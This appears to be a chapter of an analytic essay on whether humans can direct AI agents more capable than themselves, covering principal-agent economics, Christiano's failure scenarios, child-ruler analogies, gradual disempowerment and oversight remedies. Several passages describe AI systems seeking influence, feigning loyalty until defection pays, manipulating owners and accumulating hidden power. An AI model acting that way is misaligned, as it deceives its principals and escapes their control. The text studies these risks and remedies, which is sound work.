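People do not need to keep every skill that AI takes over. An absentee planter could judge his sugar crop without knowing how to boil cane juice, and an owner of software does not need to remember code syntax. Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing to matter less as AI improves, and left it out of their quiz. An owner must be able to tell good results from bad, and the skill this takes depends on how soon the results become visible.

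A hospital manager who has never performed a colonoscopy can compare doctors' detection rates, or the rates with and without AI, if laboratories confirm which growths were adenomas. In the audit calculation, the manager then has a high *q*, the chance of spotting a problem, without any medical skill. But the manager cannot tell from these rates whether a doctor missed a growth in a particular patient, who may find out years later by developing cancer. Badly designed software can also work for years before anyone needs to change it. When results come late, somebody has to be able to recognise mistakes in the work itself. This ability is close to the debugging skill that the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment most lacked.

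People may not be able to learn to recognise mistakes in work they have never done. The editors in the Harvard study had presumably spent years reading and writing reviews. Bainbridge thought that people taught in a classroom without practical exercises would not understand or remember what they were taught. If so, trainees would have to do some of the work themselves, even when AI could do it better and the results were useful only as practice.

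An owner can at least test whether supervisors are still competent. Suppose a trainer plants 20 known errors in a set of practice work and the supervisors find 8. Their *q* for errors of that kind is 0.4, and the owner can learn this even if he couldn't find any of the errors himself. The trainer has to keep the exercise separate from real work, since Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a live system if someone makes it fail on purpose. The test also covers only the mistakes that the trainer knows how to plant, and a capable AI system might make others.

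Supervisors would still have to keep up with the volume of real work. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. The company that He and colleagues studied did the opposite, and it measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect the loss of human review. Owners could choose slower AI that their supervisors understood, or use AI advisers to check faster AI. If they chose the slower AI, they would have to accept lower output than competitors that kept using the faster kind.

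## Whether a less capable principal can direct a more capable agent

People would need slower AI, or AI advisers to check faster AI, only if more capable agents are harder to direct than less capable ones. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that they are. In 2019 he and several AI researchers began arguing about whether a principal who understands little can still get good results from an agent with far greater understanding.

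### Christiano's fear and Hanson's monarch

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects AI to become very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. A system that learns by trial and error to reduce reported crime will do whatever lowers the figure, whether that means preventing crime or making it harder to report. Christiano imagines investors whose companies make ever larger profits, and whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world as they wished. At first people could notice such failures and choose better measures. But he expects that job to become too complicated for them, so they would hand it to AI systems that again pursued something easy to measure. Because people would keep getting richer, they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

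Christiano also fears AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, so a system that wants influence has reason to perform well. Good results therefore don't show whether a system is loyal. He thinks it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he doesn't know how often. They would do useful work until they had more to gain by disobeying, for example during a war or a serious cyberattack.

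In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that economists have studied what makes agents hard to direct. Agents are harder to direct when they can hide what they know and do, when luck strongly affects the results, when nobody else could do the job, and when they can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not one of these factors. Most economic models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents in them usually take only modest rents. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if AI doubled what people got from their agents, people would lose about twice as much to them but still be better off. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with clever advisers than with less clever ones.

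An agent can enrich himself and still serve a less capable principal well, as Cardinal Mazarin did. He governed France for Louis XIV, who became king at four. Mazarin made one of the largest private fortunes in the country, but he also overcame a series of revolts, and by the time he died in 1661 the king's position was much stronger. A more honest but less able minister might have left Louis worse off.

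In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) answers Hanson with examples of child rulers who fared worse. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III. Ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong also cites the Guangxu Emperor of China, although he was 27 when his former regent confined him. Economists mostly study places where courts punish agents who go too far. Armstrong argues that Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that could restrain AI, and that people can't count on having them.

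A reader who commented on Armstrong's post objected that anyone can collect stories of betrayed kings. Testing whether a wide gap in understanding makes betrayal more likely would require comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers, and nobody in the exchange had those figures. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because a child king usually lacks soldiers of his own as well as experience. Edward also did not choose his protector, whereas Hanson's monarch does. Armstrong is right, though, that enforcement matters more than economists' models suggest. Turanshah was a well-informed adult, and his father's mamluks still killed him. A more capable agent might be no more likely to want power, but it would be more likely to succeed if it tried to seize it.

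### What the economic models leave out

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether the research supports either side. Christiano told them he did not expect AI agents to take enormous rents. He feared they would take ordinary ones, save them, and later use the influence they had built up.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose people own capital of 100, which earns 10 a year. Their AI agents keep 1 as a rent and reinvest it at the same 10 percent, while the people spend the other 9. After *t* years, the agents' capital is

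10 × (1.1ᵗ − 1),

which reaches 100 after about 25 years. The people have as much to spend as ever, but they now own only half of the total. If the agents took 2 a year instead of 1, this would happen after 19 years. If the agents took 1 and the people reinvested their 9, it would take about 76 years. So the owners' own saving matters more here than a doubling of the rent. The sum also assumes that AI agents can keep what they take. They cannot legally own property, but Carlier and Davidson suggest that they might take their rents as extra computing power. A system that its user switches off after each task might be unable to save anything.

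Economists have written little about principals who are less intelligent than their agents. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers where the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson give an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which this is untrue. People ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and it invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst cannot show how likely such a surprise is.

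A few economists have dropped this assumption. In one model, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve this month's results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so, and the employer predictably loses. Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of this kind would help, because the important question is what AI systems will be able to do, and a modeller has to assume the answer.

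Hanson disagreed, arguing that economists build these models to explain real relationships, which involve many things the principal has not thought of. If such ignorance caused large problems that the models missed, he argued, economists would have had good reason to study it. He added that simple models can be useful even when their results are obvious, as with supply and demand, and that anyone who thinks AI is a special case should produce a model that shows it.

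This is a fair point about ordinary business, but most employers are about as intelligent as their managers, so economists have had little reason to study a wide gap in intelligence. And if every agent in a model reasons perfectly, the model can't show what happens as agents become more intelligent. Carlier and Davidson point out that small changes in the assumptions can also change the results completely. The research is therefore poor evidence against Christiano's fear, but it doesn't support the fear.

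Carlier and Davidson also argue that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI agents, they would promptly notice and stop using the agents. A reader commented on their post that people might not notice, might find the losses smaller than the benefits, or might fear falling behind competitors. Nauru's trust, for example, took ten months to notice a much simpler problem.

### Handing over one decision or all of them

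Later work tries to calculate when an imperfect agent is good enough. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its "reach", the range of opportunities it can find.

In one of their examples, with the amounts given here in pounds, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box is equally likely to contain £3, £8 or a bill for £5, so she gains £2 on average if she always opens it. She can instead let Bob decide, and he first learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. But he values the contents at either £4 more or £3 less than she does, and she doesn't know which. Alice would gain an average of £1.92 if Bob decided, so she should decide for herself. If Bob shared her aims exactly, she would gain an average of £2.33. His knowledge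 therefore adds 33 pence to her average gain, but his different aims reduce it by 42 pence.

An agent's access to more options can make up for such a cost. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and gains an average of 67 pence by choosing sensibly. Bob has the same beliefs and aims, but he also has access to two better boxes, so he averages £1.90. Alice would do better with Bob even if he charged £1 each time. An agent with more options can also harm the principal, for example by involving her in high-stakes negotiations that she would never have entered herself.

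Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if the agent's aims are almost perfectly aligned with hers. An owner who lets an AI system choose office supplies can tolerate some bias, because the worst result is overpaying for a few chairs. People who had stopped working would be much closer to handing over everything, so they would need to either have almost perfectly aligned agents or keep some important decisions for themselves. They would also need sensible estimates of how accurate and how biased their agents were. Alice has these estimates in the examples, but an owner who can't judge the work may not.

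### How AI agents differ from stewards and ministers

A landowner had to accept a steward's character more or less as he found it, but developers can shape an AI system's aims before anyone uses it. If they do this well, there may be no conflict of interest to manage. However, the developer shapes these aims rather than the owner, and can reward only what looks like good behaviour. Christiano sees some hope in the gradual way developers change AI systems, because a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to gain by pretending to have them.

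An AI agent is easier to replace than a human one because it can be copied. Good attorneys were scarce on Nevis, but copies of one good AI manager could run every estate on the island, and an owner could test a copy on a thousand old decisions before using it. Carlier and Davidson think easy copying might increase competition and keep rents low. That competition would require rival systems, since copies of a single system may not compete with one another.

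Copies of an AI system can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a human manager who has a 1 percent chance of ruining the firm in any year. About ten firms fail each year. If the firms all use the same AI system, and it has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that ruins them all, the long-run average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 firms fail at once about once a century. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to direct, and copies might coordinate without communicating, because each would respond to the same situation in the same way.

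Better records help the owner of an AI agent. A company can store every payment and message the agent sends, while a planter never heard what his attorney said to friends over dinner. But these records may not explain the agent's decisions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses AI systems that give tasks to other AI systems. The supervising system doesn't see everything the others have read, can't easily interpret the numbers that determine their behaviour, and often gets only an explanation they write after the decision. An AI supervisor therefore has some of the same difficulties as a human one.

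Rauba and colleagues recommend borrowing solutions from economics, and illustrate one with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. A rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. A $100 bonus for a rich find is enough to make the miner work hard, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The owner doesn't need to know anything about mining, as long as the miner can't fake the gold. It is less clear what would serve as a bonus for an AI agent.

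Speed is useful when markets change, but it leaves less time to correct mistakes. If an owner reviews contracts once a month, a bad policy will run for about 15 days on average before the review. A manager who signs one contract a day will have signed 15 bad ones by then, and an AI system that signs 10,000 a day will have signed 150,000. The owner could limit the damage by requiring approval for large or irreversible payments, though some good deals would be lost while waiting for approval.

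### Choosing between AI advisers

AI could also advise the owner or audit the work done for them. A child king rarely had a second minister as clever as the first to check the first one's accounts, but people could afford several AI advisers if these became cheap.

Owners who can't judge a manager probably can't judge an adviser either, but they can compare several advisers. Suppose an owner asks three advisers about every contract and rejects it if at least two object. Each adviser spots a bad contract with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a good one with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, the owner rejects 78 percent of the bad contracts and only 3 percent of the good ones. If one objection were enough, the owner would reject 97 percent of the bad contracts but also 27 percent of the good ones. If the advisers are identical copies that always agree, the owner rejects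 70 percent of the bad contracts and 10 percent of the good ones under either rule, the same as with one adviser.

Comparing two advisers' answers is useful only if the advisers make different mistakes. Even systems from rival companies may have learned from much the same text. An owner could test for this with old contracts that the advisers had not seen and whose results were already known. If each adviser misses 30 percent of the bad contracts and their mistakes are independent, about 9 percent will get past both. If 25 percent get past both, the second adviser adds very little. The test is less informative about new kinds of contract, where both advisers might be wrong for a reason that never came up in the old ones.

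Advisers can also argue with one another. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. They hoped that debate would reduce a question too hard for the judge to a smaller one the judge could answer. If one adviser says that a bank is holding the owner's money and the other says it isn't, the owner can telephone the bank. Nauru's trustees could have exposed a fraud with such a call. But an argument over the safety of a new drug might never reduce to a single fact an amateur could check, and the more persuasive adviser might win with the weaker case.

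If owners keep whichever adviser makes them feel most confident, advisers will compete to reassure them, and the owners may end up like Christiano's deluded investors. It would be safer to choose the advisers who had found the most faults that later events confirmed. Norwegian politicians had some protection of this kind when three oil companies with different interests gave them competing accounts. Rival AI advisers could greatly improve an owner's chance of spotting a bad manager, but someone the owner trusts must eventually be able to tell which adviser was right.

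### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if each AI system did what its developers intended. People influence governments by voting and companies by choosing what to buy. They also have leverage while these institutions need their work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, because a government that no longer needed its people's work would have less reason to respect their votes.

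Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence over the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI could pay for laws that suit them. AI systems could produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Officials might keep the right to approve decisions but depend on AI to tell them what they are approving. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might lead to human extinction.

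In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking will probably organise against it, as people have resisted earlier technologies, and conflict could change how AI develops. Expectations alone can also have large effects. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause social upheaval before such AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

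This makes an unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. If Borretti is right about leverage, workers could still stop production by resisting early, but they would have little to withhold once AI did their jobs.

Other critics think AI that faithfully served its users would prevent the decline. A user could ask where society was heading and, if the answer was bad, ask what to do about it. They also find it easier to imagine a few shareholders or officials with far too much power than a world where no human has any. If AI-run companies kept paying profits to shareholders, those shareholders could still decide how to spend the money. Defenders of the argument reply that many AI systems will work for companies and governments, whose aims already differ from the public's. An honest adviser might also tell a citizen that the whole system of government needed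 reform, which one citizen could do little about.

Most people would have little say whether a few humans directed AI or none did, but the two cases call for different remedies. If a few shareholders could still direct AI, capable agents would be controllable, and everyone else would mainly need a larger share of votes and ownership. If no human could direct it, spreading ownership more widely wouldn't give anyone control over it.

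### Remedies and their costs

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Several partial remedies exist, but each would involve a trade-off.

A country could train a corps of people to supervise AI, much as Norway sent engineers to learn inside Mobil. A corps of 300,000 people, at £100,000 each per year for pay and training, would cost £30 billion a year. An economy productive enough to let most people stop working could probably afford that. The members would also need real work to practise on. The corps would fail if AI systems came to reason so much better than people that no training would let its members follow them. Until then, the public would depend on a small group with rare knowledge and would need a way to check that group.

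Independent AI auditors could keep up with a capable AI system more easily than human auditors could. A regulator could assign and pay them, as researchers did with human auditors in Gujarat, and require each to come from a different developer than the system it checked. Important tasks would then need at least two AI systems, and some decisions would have to wait while people settled disagreements between them. Christiano objects that a checker must have some advantage in knowledge over the system it checks. Checkers of very capable AI would therefore have to be AI too, and training might make them seek influence as well. The Gujarat auditors improved without becoming more capable than the people running the plants they inspected, but others could check their measurements by repeating them, which is rarely possible with management decisions.

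Some researchers want to build AI that makes people more capable instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI work in areas such as law and science to remain understandable to humans, and creating AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. Requiring work to be understandable would mean giving up some good solutions that nobody could explain and waiting for explanations of the rest. The human contribution might also shrink until it made no difference. For some years, teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing chess alone, but the programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. And a person who always accepts a delegate's advice still can't judge the agent giving it.

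A stricter proposal, from the argument that human owners of capital could decline as the landowners did, would ban AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction, but allow agents that carry out limited tasks on instruction. Owners would need less judgement than under the other remedies, because an agent that only does short tasks has little chance to build up influence over many years. But people would still have to choose the tasks, and would lose whatever AI could have earned by planning further ahead.

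Part of the argument for the ban is that businesses have little reason to build fully independent agents. This may be true while people still work, but an owner who had stopped working would want a manager that needed no instructions. A country that allowed such managers might also grow faster than its neighbours, which would then be under pressure to allow them too. The ban would therefore probably need an international agreement and inspectors who understood AI well enough to enforce it.
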